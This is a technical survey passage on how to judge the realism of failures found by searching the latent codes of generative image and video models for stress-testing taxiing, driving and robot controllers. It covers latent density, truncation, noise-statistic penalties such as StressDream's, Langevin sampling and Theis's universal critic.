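The link to file size makes sense because an ideal compressor would use short descriptions for images of high density, and a smooth image takes little to describe. But a kind of scene can have short descriptions and still be rare. Suppose that in clear weather each of the taxiing controller's 128 pixels varies unpredictably over 10 percent of the brightness range, and that in fog it varies over only 2 percent. If the values are evenly spread, the density per pixel is 10 in clear weather and 50 in fog. Over 128 pixels, this raises the log density of a foggy frame above that of a clear one by 128 × ln 5, or 206 nats. If only one frame in a thousand is foggy, that rarity lowers the foggy frame's log density by 6.9 nats. A typical foggy frame would therefore have a log density 199 nats higher than a typical clear one, even though clear frames are about a thousand times as common.

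The foggy frames score so high because, like the origin of the latent space, they fill a tiny volume. Correcting for the generator's stretching doesn't remove this problem.

Real models can behave this way for image changes that would affect a controller. Karczewski and colleagues cite a case in which pasting a grey patch into an image raised the density that a flow model assigned to it. A search that uses image density to find "plausible" failures could well rank a runway with some of its markings missing above one with all of them.

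Low density doesn't reliably indicate a bad image either. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) tried to generate rare but realistic images. They found that the diffusion model's density estimates didn't match human judgment or several other measures of rarity, so they measured rarity from an image classifier's features instead. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of real images and counted an image as rare if its features lay far from the Gaussian's center.

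Steering the sampler gently towards rare images worked, but strong steering made image quality collapse, because broken images are also rare. Adding a second signal, from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, restored much of the quality while the images stayed rare. The region of rare images therefore contains both unusual real scenes and plain errors, and it took a separate signal to keep the errors out.

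### Why shorter codes give smoother images

A later paper, *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), connects the two kinds of experiment. Researchers had already noticed that shrinking a diffusion model's noise array removes detail from the picture but keeps its content. Karczewski et al. worked out when this should happen.

For a standard Gaussian, the direction in which the log density rises fastest at a code z is −z, straight towards the origin. A small step in that direction changes the image x = g(z) in the direction −J(z)z, where J is the Jacobian. The image density rises, or at least doesn't fall, if this change points the same way as the gradient of the image's log density:

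∇ log p_X(x) · (−J(z) z) ≥ 0

They call this condition score alignment. It always holds when each denoising step is a linear function of the image, but it can fail otherwise. In their tests on random codes, it held for 97 percent of those in a CIFAR-10 model and all of those in EDM2, a larger model that makes 512-by-512 images of everyday objects.

So in these models, scaling a code toward the origin usually raises both the latent density and the image density, and the picture loses detail. In EDM2, simpler ordinary images also tend to have higher log density, with a correlation of up to 84 percent between negative log density and PNG file size. The correlation was strongest when density was measured partway through denoising. This is better evidence than the earlier 97 percent because it doesn't rely on artificially blurred pictures.

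Under score alignment, the latent density and the image density change in the same direction when a code is shortened or lengthened. This only compares versions of one image. Two failures from separate searches normally have codes in different directions, so score alignment doesn't establish that the one with the higher latent score also has the higher image density.

Knowing the density of each image would not settle which failure is more plausible. Karczewski and colleagues compared 16 classes of objects in EDM2 and found that image density differs greatly between classes, for example between foxes and whistles. A ranking of driving failures by image density would probably also reflect how much of each frame is empty road or sky.

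### Truncation in GANs

The evidence from GANs suggests the opposite. Truncation, which pulls codes towards their average, is a standard way to make GAN images look better, though it makes them less varied. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured how truncation affects generated tests for image classifiers.

They used StyleGAN2, which works in two stages. A small network first turns the Gaussian code z into an intermediate code w, and a second network turns w into the image. Truncation moves w towards the average intermediate code w̄:

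w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.6 the code keeps 60 percent of its distance from the average.

The main procedure searches for pairs of similar images that the classifier labels differently. It starts with a random code and a class, such as the digit 3, and generates an untruncated image to find which other classes the classifier ranks highest. It then generates a truncated version and gradually mixes in features from one of those rival classes. A binary search finds the smallest amount of mixing that changes the classifier's label, provided the image stays close to the truncated original. The target was 25 pairs per setting.

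Two people then judged whether each altered image was still a valid example of its original class, without knowing the truncation level or the classifier's answer. A valid image reveals a real fault, since the classifier misclassifies an image that people still place in the original class.

| Dataset | ψ | Valid images out of 25 | Variety of valid images | Starting codes tried | Reported fault rate |
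|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0 | 11 (44%) | 0.194 | 504 | 2.18% |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 20 (80%) | 0.152 | 455 | 4.39% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 17 (68%) | 0.143 | 448 | 3.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 13 (52%) | 0.424 | 275 | 4.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 17 (68%) | 0.383 | 158 | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 16 (64%) | 0.338 | 118 | 13.5% |

Variety here is the average perceptual difference between pairs of valid images. It fell by about a fifth on MNIST at ψ = 0.6 and by a tenth on CIFAR-10. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the assessors already accepted 23 of 25 images without truncation, so there was little room to improve.

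The counts are small. If truncation made no difference and the images were independent, a gap as large as the one on MNIST between ψ = 1.0 and ψ = 0.6 would appear about 2 percent of the time. This figure does not correct for choosing the best of several values of ψ. Under the same assumptions, a gap as large as the one on CIFAR-10 would appear almost 40 percent of the time. The evidence for digits is therefore fairly good, but the result for photographs could easily be chance.

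The fault rate doesn't add much independent evidence, because the reported figures equal the number of valid images divided by the number of starting codes. On CIFAR-10 the rate more than doubled mainly because the search needed fewer starting codes to find its 25 pairs. That is useful to a tester with a limited budget, but it doesn't mean the classifier fails on a larger share of realistic images.

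A simpler variant used truncation without mixing, lowering ψ step by step until the classifier's label changed. On Fashion MNIST, 93 starting codes gave 25 such changes, and the assessors accepted every image. In one MNIST example, the classifier correctly labelled a malformed untruncated digit but mislabelled it at ψ = 0.55, where the digit looked right. Moving towards the average can therefore reveal real failures as well as improve image quality.

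None of this shows that a high Gaussian density gives better StyleGAN images. Truncation acts on w, whose distribution isn't Gaussian, and w̄ is the average w over many random codes, which generally differs from the w that the zero code would give. The published StyleGAN2 program also starts by rescaling every Gaussian code to a fixed length, so two codes with the same direction give the same w even if their densities differ. The Gaussian score therefore ranks failures found with StyleGAN2 by the original length of their codes, which has no effect on the image.

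### Rare codes and disagreeing controllers

Most of these experiments covered only images. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether networks fail more often on images generated at unusual distances from the origin. Its tool, CIT4DNN, uses VAEs with low-dimensional codes. The five datasets include images from the taxiing experiment of Julian and colleagues and from a driving simulator.

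The tool divides the range of each latent number into 20 intervals of equal probability. It then builds a set of codes in which every combination of intervals for any three latent numbers appears at least once. Every code must also lie within a chosen range of distances from the origin. Ordinary tests used the central 99 percent of distances. The rarest tests used distances outside the central 99.99 percent but inside the central 99.9999 percent, where about one random code in 10,000 falls.

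These rare distances lie on both sides of the typical one. The runway model has 8 latent numbers and a typical distance of 2.8. With these limits, its rare codes lie at distances of either 0.35 to 0.62 or 5.8 to 6.7. The first group has nearly the highest latent density possible, and the second has a log density at least 16 nats lower. A density score would rank the first group at the top and the second at the bottom, although random sampling produces both equally rarely.

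Dola and colleagues ran two networks on each image and counted a fault when the networks disagreed, which let them find faults without knowing the right answers. For the runway images, they counted a fault only if the two heading estimates had opposite signs and differed by more than 5 percent of the output range.

| Images | Latent numbers | Faults at ordinary distances | Faults at the rarest distances |
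|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 12 | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 30 | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway | 8 | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving | 23 | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Faults were more common at rare distances in four of the five datasets, and nearly four times as common for digits. The driving images showed no difference, which fits the later criticism in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) that rare inputs don't necessarily expose a network's weaknesses. The driving VAE's rare codes also may not correspond to rare driving scenes, since only 27 percent of real test images had a generated image close to them, compared with 90 percent for the runway VAE.

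The extra faults are hard to interpret. Dola and colleagues measured realism only at ordinary distances, where their tests looked as realistic as random samples from the same VAE. Two networks might disagree about a rare image because it shows an unusual view of the runway, or because it is too distorted for either to read. Dola and colleagues expect that images from codes far enough out will stop resembling the training data. They also counted faults from the inner and outer distances together, so the results don't show whether short or long codes produce more faults.

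Some evidence suggests that the rare codes produce variety as well as distortion. On handwritten digits, the rare tests covered more combinations of features such as brightness and slant than the ordinary tests did, which makes them useful for exploring what a network can't handle. But rare codes contribute almost nothing to the overall failure probability. If random codes for the runway had the fault rates in the table, only about one faulty code in 7,500 would come from the rare distances.

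### Why generators differ

The effect of a code's distance from the origin depends on how much of the image's detail comes from the code. In a flow, the code has one number for every pixel value, and all the detail comes from it. In the simplest flow, the linear x = Az + b, the zero code gives b, the average of all images, which for faces is a blur. Trained flows aren't linear, but the blurry face that Chávez got from the zero code looks like the same effect.

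A diffusion model also starts with as many numbers as the image or compressed image it produces. For the first step, the network is trained on noise of a particular strength. If the numbers are scaled down, they vary less than that noise, and the network probably treats the shortfall as a sign that the picture is smooth. If they are scaled up too far, the excess can survive as clutter or spurious texture. This would explain why Samuel and colleagues saw quality fall both above and below a norm of 128.

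A GAN usually has a much shorter code, so the network has to produce most of the fine texture itself. The discriminator easily detects blurry images, so training pushes the generator to produce sharp ones. Codes near StyleGAN's average w̄ tend to give ordinary-looking, sharp images. The generator saw fewer codes far from the average during training, and it makes more mistakes there. Moving codes toward the average removes many of these mistakes, but moving them too far makes the images too alike.

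VAEs have short codes like GANs, but most learn by reproducing training images as closely as possible, which favors blurry images when the code doesn't determine the details. Truncation may therefore not help them as much as it helps GANs. Merabishvili and colleagues limit their conclusions to StyleGAN-based generators.

### Ranking failures by radius

When failures come from ordinary random noise, their ranking by latent density mostly reflects chance and carries almost no information about realism. In Stable Diffusion, the standard deviation of the noise arrays' lengths is only about 0.6 percent of the mean, and a change that small is unlikely to be visible in the image.

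The score does more harm when a search maximises it. In a flow or a diffusion model, the search can shorten the code until the picture loses detail, and missing detail can itself cause a failure. If the search blurs away the centreline dashes that a taxiing controller relies on, the aircraft may leave the taxiway because of a flaw in the image rather than a condition on a real runway, and the latent score will rank that failure near the top. Failures that depend on fine texture, such as skid marks that resemble a line, will tend to rank lower or disappear. Keeping the code near its typical distance from the origin prevents this distortion but, as the averaging experiment showed, doesn't guarantee a good image.

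With a StyleGAN, distance from w̄ could be a rough indicator of visual artifacts. It seems safer to use one value of ψ for the whole search, chosen by having people check sample images at several values, than to treat a failure at ψ = 0.6 as more plausible than one at ψ = 0.8. In the MNIST results, the number of images the assessors accepted didn't rise steadily as codes moved inward. They accepted 16 at ψ = 0.8, 14 at 0.7, 20 at 0.6 and 17 at 0.5.

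A tester can also check whether length matters for a given failure by keeping the direction of the failing code, changing its length in small steps, and running the controller on each resulting image or video. If the controller fails only at lengths where the markings have faded, the generator is the likely cause. If it fails over a range of lengths where the pictures still look real, the controller itself probably has a weakness, and the exact latent density of the code that first revealed it matters little.

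## Failure searches that keep latent codes typical

A failure search changes a latent code step by step so that the controller does worse. This goal does not keep the code similar to the random codes for which the generator works well. A tester can leave the code unconstrained, reward a high latent density, reward a typical length, or reward several statistics of random noise at once. The same search finds very different codes depending on this choice, which is easiest to see with a failure objective simple enough to solve by hand.

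### Where each kind of search ends

Suppose the failure objective is F(z) = a (u · z), where u is a fixed unit vector and a is positive. For a random code z, u · z is a standard Gaussian, so its absolute value rarely exceeds 3. The rest of the code has no effect on F. Let the code have d = 16,384 dimensions, as in Stable Diffusion, so that its typical length is 128.

With no constraint, gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction where the objective rises fastest, adds the same multiple of u at each step, so the component along u grows without limit. The code's length changes little at first. Raising the component from 0 to 20 makes it far larger than it would be in any random draw, but lengthens the code only from 128 to 129.6, about two standard deviations of the length of random codes.

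A reward for latent density changes the objective to a (u · z) − λ‖z‖²/2, where λ is the weight of the reward. Its only maximum is at z = (a/λ) u. The parts of the code that don't contribute to the failure shrink to zero, and the final length is a/λ, regardless of d. In a diffusion model, this leads to pictures without detail. Adaptive stress testing has the same tendency, because it ranks the failing code nearest the origin highest.

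The usual reward for a typical length is

K(z) = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

*CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) and *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) both add K when optimising the noise of image generators. Up to a constant, K is the log of the chi density of the code's length, so it adds a term to the Gaussian log density that accounts for the greater volume farther from the origin.

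With r = ‖z‖, the derivative of K is (d − 1)/r − r, which is zero at r = √(d − 1), or 127.996 in the example. The second derivative there is −2, so near its maximum K falls by about (r − √(d − 1))². K is therefore about 1 nat below its maximum for a code whose norm is one unit above or below this value. The same one-unit change in norm changes the log density by about 128 nats, and the shorter code always has the higher density.

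With K in place of the log density, the search in the example ends at a code of length about 128 that points exactly along u. That length is typical, but the code's component along u is also about 128, while a typical code's is between −3 and 3. The search has replaced all the noise with a single pattern. Adding more statistics to the score can rule out some such patterns, but only those the statistics detect.

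Real searches rarely get this far, partly because they take few, small steps. Kasaei and colleagues maximise four automatic scores of how well an image matches its text prompt, plus 0.01 times K. They cap each score's gradient at a length of 0.01 and take 50 steps with a learning rate of 1. The scores can therefore move the code by at most 0.04 per step, or 2 in total. For a code of length 128, this cap probably does more than K to keep the length typical.

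Moving a latent code a short distance can still change the image a lot. When Kasaei and colleagues applied their method to SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, human ratings of how well the image matched the prompt rose from 0.46 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the search from five random codes and keeping the best result raised the rating to 0.75. A failure search that moves only a short distance will probably need several starting points too.

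### Codes with the right length and the wrong content

The simplest atypical code that passes a length check is (1, 1, …, 1). Its length is exactly √d, where d is the number of entries, so it has the same latent density as an average sample. But the average of its entries is 1. In a random code, that average has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so with 16,384 entries the all-ones code's average is 128 standard deviations above the expected value.

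In *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) tested nearly the same code, a vector with equal entries scaled to the most likely length. They gave it to two image generators, a diffusion version of Stable Diffusion and the later Stable Diffusion 3, and neither produced a proper image. Random codes rescaled to the same length gave realistic images, so the length did not cause the failures.

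One proposal is to test whether a code could be a random Gaussian sample, instead of listing every property that a network might depend on. A standard test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value t, it compares the share of the code's entries below t with Φ(t), the share expected for Gaussian numbers, and it records the largest gap. The p-value is the probability that a true Gaussian sample would show a gap at least that large.

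For the all-ones code, the gap is 0.84, because no entry lies below 1 while 84 percent of Gaussian numbers do. The diffusion model's codes have 36,864 numbers, judging by the log density that Bodin and colleagues report for the origin. At that size, a gap of 0.01 has a p-value of about one in a thousand. The test also rejects the zero code, whose gap is 0.5, even though that code has the highest density.

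Bodin and colleagues applied the test to codes recovered from 200 real photographs by running the generator backwards with varying numbers of steps. With few steps, most p-values were 10⁻⁵⁰ or lower and the codes reproduced their photographs badly. With more steps, both the p-values and the reproductions improved. Still, many codes that reproduced their photographs well had extremely low p-values.

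Bodin and colleagues generated images from codes partway between two recovered codes, and found that many of the bad images came from pairs with low p-values. Accepting only codes that reproduced their photograph and had a p-value above 0.001 avoided many of these bad images. A failure search that starts from a recorded camera image faces the same risk, since a good first image doesn't guarantee good images at nearby codes.

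The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also miss atypical codes because it ignores the order of the entries. If a tester sorts a random code so that its numbers rise smoothly across the frame, the result looks nothing like noise, but its length and p-value are unchanged.

### The three penalties in StressDream

Seo and colleagues combine three statistics in StressDream, their method for steering video models towards bad outcomes. The first is the norm term, −(‖z‖ − √d)², which is practically the same as K near its maximum.

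The isotropy term checks whether different parts of the code vary independently and by the right amount. StressDream shuffles the entries, cuts them into m blocks z₁, …, z_m of k numbers each, and computes

Σ̂ = (1/m) (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_m z_mᵀ)

For Gaussian noise, this k-by-k matrix should be close to the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term is −(1/k) ‖Σ̂ − I‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. StressDream averages this term over many shuffles.

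The spectral-whiteness term looks at patterns across the frame. A Fourier transform splits each two-dimensional slice of noise into waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. In Gaussian noise, all of these have the same average power. StressDream groups the waves into B frequency bands, computes the average power p_b in each, and penalises the variance between bands:

−(1/B) Σ_b (p_b − p̄)²

where p̄ is the mean over the bands.

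The table below evaluates the terms, without their minus signs, for some simple codes. It uses the driving model's dimension of 921,600 and block size of 192.

| Code | Norm penalty | Isotropy penalty | Whiteness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian code | about 0.5 | about 0.04 | near 0 |
| All zeros | 921,600 | 1 | 0 |
| All ones | 0 | 191 | large |
| One entry of 960, the rest zero | 0 | 191 | 0 |
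| Random code sorted into a smooth ramp | about 0.5 | about 0.04 | large |

Each penalty misses at least one of these codes. The isotropy term misses the ramp because, averaged over many shuffles, it depends on which values the code contains and hardly at all on where they are. Seo and colleagues intend this term to catch local patterns, but only the whiteness term responds to how the values are arranged.

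A code can pass all three tests and still be atypical. In the linear example, if the direction u happens to look like white noise, a code of length √d along u passes all three, although a random code would almost never align so closely with u. Some ordinary noise also produces bad images, as the earlier report of distorted pictures from codes that pass statistical tests shows.

A code can also fail these tests and still make a good image. Harrington and colleagues started two text-to-image models from mildly "pink" noise, in which power rises about 1.6 times for each tenfold drop in frequency. An automatic score trained on human preferences barely changed for SDXL-Turbo (0.284 with white noise and 0.285 with pink) and fell slightly for Flux.1 schnell (from 0.304 to 0.297). Pink noise also gave more varied images. A strong whiteness penalty may therefore exclude codes that a tester would want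 to keep, although this experiment used still images and only a small departure from white noise.

### A simulated car whose failures are known

With most video models, nobody knows which outcomes are truly possible, so Seo and colleagues built a small test where they could know this. A simulated car drives at 1 metre per second and turns at a commanded rate, but at each 0.05-second step it has a 20 percent chance of turning the opposite way. The car fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 metres.

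They trained a video model on 4,000 random drives. It predicts one image at a time from the current image, the steering command and 1,024 noise numbers. The test set had 5,000 starting positions with fixed command sequences. For each, they simulated the true car 10,000 times and counted a failure as possible if at least one run entered the circle. They then searched for noise that would take the car into the circle in the video model.

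The search with all three penalties found most of the possible failures and seldom reported one for a drive that was safe in the simulations. Without the penalties, it reported many failures that the real dynamics did not produce. Ordinary random generation rarely gave false alarms but often missed failures, even when the researchers kept the worst of ten samples.

They also ran the search in the opposite direction, for noise that kept the car as far from danger as possible. Without the penalties, the video model showed cars reaching safer positions than the dynamics allowed, but with them the results stayed within what the true car could achieve. The penalties therefore did more than make the search less likely to report failures.

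Seo and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time to see which mattered. The last column below is their estimate of how far the generated images lie from the training images.

| Search | Lowest log-likelihood of the code's length | Isotropy penalty | Whiteness penalty | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, random noise | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 167.1 |
| All three penalties | −6.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 171.7 |
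| Without whiteness | −6.3 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 172.2 |
| Without isotropy | −5.6 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 187.3 |
| Without norm | −31.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 206.1 |
| No penalties | −717.6 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 696.6 |

The norm penalty mattered most in this small model, and the whiteness penalty made almost no difference to the images. If the search lengthened the code, the value of −717.6 corresponds to a length of about 62 units, compared with a typical length of 32.

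The distance in the last column is the squared length of the Gaussian code that a second network maps each image back to. If that mapping were exact, ordinary images would score about 1,024, the number of dimensions. They score 167, so the column is useful for comparing searches but not as an absolute measure.

Random noise has a whiteness penalty of 0.03, while the full search lowers the penalty to 0.00. The optimised noise is whiter than real noise because the penalty favours perfect whiteness, which random samples never reach. This excess whiteness does not seem to have harmed the images, but a tester could avoid it by penalising a statistic only when it falls outside the normal range for random codes.

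Seo and colleagues also tested classifier guidance, which steers the image towards failure during denoising without changing the initial noise. The noise statistics were the same as for random generation, but the distance from the training images rose to 194.5 and the method gave many false alarms. Checking the initial noise is therefore useful only if the search has no other way to change the image.

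The 10,000 simulations can't rule out very rare failures. A steering reversal happens in a fifth of all steps, so ten particular reversals in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, and the simulations would almost certainly miss them. A search that chooses the noise for each step could string such reversals together, and the run would be extremely improbable even though each code in it looked typical. The low number of false alarms suggests that such runs were uncommon in the experiment.

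### Driving videos and a robot arm

For larger models, Seo and colleagues describe the bad outcome in words. They give a vision-language model the generated clip and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a collision occurs. The search maximises log p(yes) − log p(no), the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, with the three penalties included in the objective.

Computing the exact gradient requires working back through 50 denoising steps, which takes too much memory for the driving model. StressDream instead computes how the finished video should change and applies a scaled version of that change directly to the noise. On the robot-arm model, which is small enough to test both methods, this shortcut raised the score but the exact gradient did not. Seo and colleagues suspect that the exact gradient failed because of rounding errors and vanishing gradients.

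The driving model, Vista, generates 2.5 seconds of video from a code of 921,600 noise numbers. StressDream changes this code in 20 steps, each capped at a length of 1, and rescales it to length √d (960, where d is the number of noise numbers) whenever its length is off by more than 3. The search can therefore move a code by only about 20 units, while two random codes are typically 1,358 units apart. Seo and colleagues call it a local refinement, not a search of all possible futures. A check on length alone would miss a 20-unit move perpendicular to the code, which changes its length only from 960 to 960.2.

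They tested the driving model on 100 scenes from eight types of event, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car merging. They also tested it on 200 recorded collisions, starting each video shortly before the crash. The search produced the requested event more reliably than random sampling with the same number of attempts. Without the penalties, the videos matched the request less well and looked worse. Even with the penalties, video quality declined somewhat in the later steps.

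In one example, the researchers asked for a shorter distance to the car ahead. With the penalties, that car stayed stopped while the camera car drove on. Without them, the video showed distorted vehicle shapes sliding backwards. The gap shrinks in both videos, but a tester can learn something about traffic only from the first.

The robot-arm model, Ctrl-World, uses 57,600 noise numbers and three camera views. Seo and colleagues used recordings of successes and failures to adapt it to six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. They then gave it the starting images and arm movements from 100 recorded failures, and people judged whether the generated videos also showed a failure. Recall, the share of real failures that the videos reproduced, rose from 54 percent without steering to 94 percent with it.

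A search that made every video show a failure would also have high recall. This search did turn some recorded successes into failures, which Seo and colleagues attribute partly to risky movements that happened to work. Without known dynamics, they can't separate those cases from false alarms. The search was at least selective in individual scenes, producing a spill from an open bag of coffee beans but not from a closed one or from an open bag of sticky candy.

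Better evidence comes from a training experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a robot control policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving a tenth of the normal weight to any demonstration that the search could turn into a failure. In 20 trials per task, this raised the policy's success rate from 39 to 71 percent. The improvement suggests that many of the flagged demonstrations were risky, although it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

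In all these experiments, the search scores a fixed sequence of actions, with no controller that reacts to the generated images. A real controller might brake when the gap starts to shrink, or might make a mistake that no fixed sequence contains. A closed-loop search would also have to choose noise for later images, and StressDream currently optimises the segments of a long video one after another instead of together. The penalties keep the search within what the video model supports, which may differ from what is physically possible.

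### Sampling codes instead of climbing

Min, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *ORIGEN* that a better penalty doesn't solve the basic problem with gradient ascent on a reward plus K. If the reward is strong enough, the sum can have its maximum at a code unlike any random sample. The ascent can also stop at a local maximum where the reward is still low. And because it always heads for a peak, it tends to return similar results.

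They propose drawing codes at random from a distribution that favours high rewards:

q*(z) ∝ p(z) exp(R(z)/α)

Here p is the latent prior, R is the reward, and α sets how closely the codes must follow the prior. This distribution gives the best trade-off between a high average reward and a small departure from p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a failure search, R would measure how badly the controller does.

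To sample from q*, Min and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with fresh noise at every step:

z_new = √(1 − γ) z + γη ∇R(z) + √γ ε

The step size is γ, the strength of the reward is η = 1/(2α), and ε is a new standard Gaussian vector. The first factor shrinks the code and the last term lengthens it. With no reward, the expected squared length after a step is (1 − γ)‖z‖² + γd, which equals d if the code started at length √d. Such a step also keeps a standard Gaussian code standard Gaussian, so every statistic remains typical, not only the length.

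The shrinking factor comes from the Gaussian log density, the same term that pulls an optimiser to the origin. This term is correct in a sampler, because the added noise pushes codes outward, where there is more volume. Using K instead would count that volume twice, so with 16,384 dimensions and no reward, the sampled codes would have a length of about 181 instead of 128.

Sampling also moves codes much farther. With γ = 0.3, a value Min and colleagues use, a single step moves a code of length 128 by about 73 units even without a reward. This makes it easier to leave a poor local maximum.

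They tested the method by asking an image generator for objects that face a given direction. They compared it with ReNO, an existing method that maximizes a reward with a norm penalty, using the same generator and 50 steps for each. For single objects, 79.6 percent of ReNO's images came within 22.5 degrees of the requested direction, compared with 85.4 percent for Langevin sampling and 87.1 percent when the step size also adapted to the reward. For several objects at once, the figures were 47.8, 67.9 and 69.2 percent, in the same order. The Langevin images also scored slightly better on automatic measures of how well they matched the prompt.

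These results support the argument about local maxima better than the one about drift, since Min and colleagues compare the images, not the statistics of the codes. Their method also returns the best image among the 50 steps, which isn't a random draw from q*. A tester who wanted a fair sample of failures would have to skip that selection and run the process longer. The target would then be close to the failure distribution, provided the reward sharply separates failures from safe runs.

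### A traffic search that used the density

The density term has worked reasonably well in at least one earlier failure search. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022) looked for traffic situations in which a driving planner crashes. Their generator is a type of VAE that produces vehicles' future paths instead of images. Each vehicle has its own latent code, with a Gaussian prior whose centre depends on the map and the vehicles' past motion.

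The search starts from a recorded scene and changes the codes of the other vehicles until one hits the planner's car. Its objective includes the log density of the codes under the prior and terms that keep the codes near their starting values and prevent other collisions. A second search then looks for a path that would have avoided the crash, so the researchers can set aside crashes that no planner could prevent. Rempe and colleagues report realistic and challenging scenarios for both planners they tested.

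The most likely reason is that the centre of this prior depends on the scene, and its code should give a fairly ordinary continuation of the traffic. Pulling a code towards the centre therefore makes a vehicle drive more predictably. The pixel disturbances in the taxiing experiment had a similarly meaningful centre, since zero meant an unchanged camera image. Smoothing also does less harm here, because a path has no texture to lose and is usually realistic when smooth, whereas a smooth image may have lost its lane markings.

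The starting scene and the additional terms probably helped too, so the result doesn't show that density alone would have been enough. A strong density term could still make the traffic too tame, with every vehicle driving in the most average way at once. Before using such a term with another generator, a tester can decode the centre of the prior for several vehicle states. If the decoded images are blurred or empty, the density term will pull the search towards them.

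## Judging realism from the image instead of the latent code

A latent code can pass every check on its length and statistics and still give a bad picture, so it makes sense to score the picture itself. Image density, the obvious score, did badly earlier because blurring a photograph raises it. A model with a higher likelihood on real photographs wouldn't necessarily judge realism better, because likelihood and realism are only very loosely linked.

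### Likelihood and the quality of samples

Researchers often measure how well a model captures image density by its average log-likelihood, the mean log density that it assigns to real images left out of its training. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, take a good model with density p and mix it with a bad one, such as white noise, with density q:

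m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

This mixture produces noise 99 percent of the time. But m(x) is never less than 0.01 p(x), so

log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100

and the log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats. Models of 32-by-32 photographs can differ by thousands of nats, so a benchmark would hardly register the change. The trick also works in reverse. If q reproduces training photographs with a little invisible noise, the mixture gives convincing pictures 99 percent of the time, again for at most 4.61 nats.

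This argument is about the images a model generates, and the noisy mixture can still be used to score a given image. Suppose p is Glow, a normalizing flow that needs 3.35 bits per colour value for such photographs, according to *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024). Uniform noise needs 8 bits. Over 3,072 values, the mixture's log density is therefore about 9,900 nats higher for a typical photograph than for a noise image, so it separates the two almost perfectly even though nearly everything it generates is noise. Modern GANs, by contrast, generate excellent samples, but their density is nearly useless for judging images, as described below.

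### Probability, typicality and the universal critic

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, counts an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from P, the distribution of real images. He first explains why high probability under P is the wrong test. If a coin lands heads slightly more often than tails, the most probable sequence of a thousand flips is all heads, yet anyone who saw a simulator print that would suspect a bug. Counting the heads would catch this bug but would miss a strict alternation of heads and tails. Adding a test for every specific pattern doesn't help either, because every sequence matches some pattern with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the tester would reject them all.

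Typicality instead requires −log P(x) to be close to its average. With a fair coin, all sequences of the same length have the same probability, so all of them are typical, including a thousand heads in a row. Theis also gives the example of an image made of independent Gaussian pixels. Typicality constrains only the length of the pixel vector here, as it did for latent codes, so an optimiser can make a photograph of a runway count as typical noise by adjusting its contrast.

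Both tests assume that x came from P and then ask how usual it is. A tester wants to know whether x came from P at all, which requires comparing P with other explanations. Theis proposes the score

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

and calls it a universal critic. A high value means an unrealistic image. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is the number of bits that an ideal compressor designed for P would spend on x. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. U is therefore the number of bits that some other description saves. For a thousand heads from a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 bits, while a program that prints "heads" a thousand times might take 50, so U is about 950. For nearly all random sequences no program is much shorter than 1,000 bits, and U is close to zero or below it.

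K(x) also equals −log S(x), where S is a weighted mixture of all the probability distributions that a computer can represent, with more weight on simple ones. U is therefore the log of the likelihood ratio S(x)/P(x). A flat grey image gets a bad score even though P gives it a high density, because a very short program can draw it. White noise also gets a bad score, because a simple distribution gives it a much higher probability than P does. A photograph from the training set passes because no simple distribution gives it a higher probability than P does.

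The critic also fixes the problem in the earlier fog example. A foggy frame's narrow pixel range raises its density but also shortens its description by about the same amount, so the two effects roughly cancel. If the two kinds of weather are equally easy to describe, only a penalty of about 7 nats for the rarity of fog remains.

Theis also defines a version for batches of images, which is more sensitive because an alternative explanation that covers the whole batch has to be described only once. In failure testing, a batch of fifty foggy failures could misleadingly seem unrealistic because it doesn't resemble a random sample of real frames, even if each image could be a real photograph. A tester who wants to measure realism rather than how often fog occurs should score the images one at a time.

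Nobody can compute K exactly, since some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. One approximation replaces K with the size of the compressed image file. Generative models have a known fault: they can assign a higher density to images from another dataset than to images from the one they were trained on. Theis cites an experiment by Serrà and colleagues in which this correction, with PNG among the compressors, almost eliminated the fault. But PNG file size is a crude approximation of K. A runway with a bent centreline compresses about as well as one with a straight centreline, so the correction doesn't help detect the bend.

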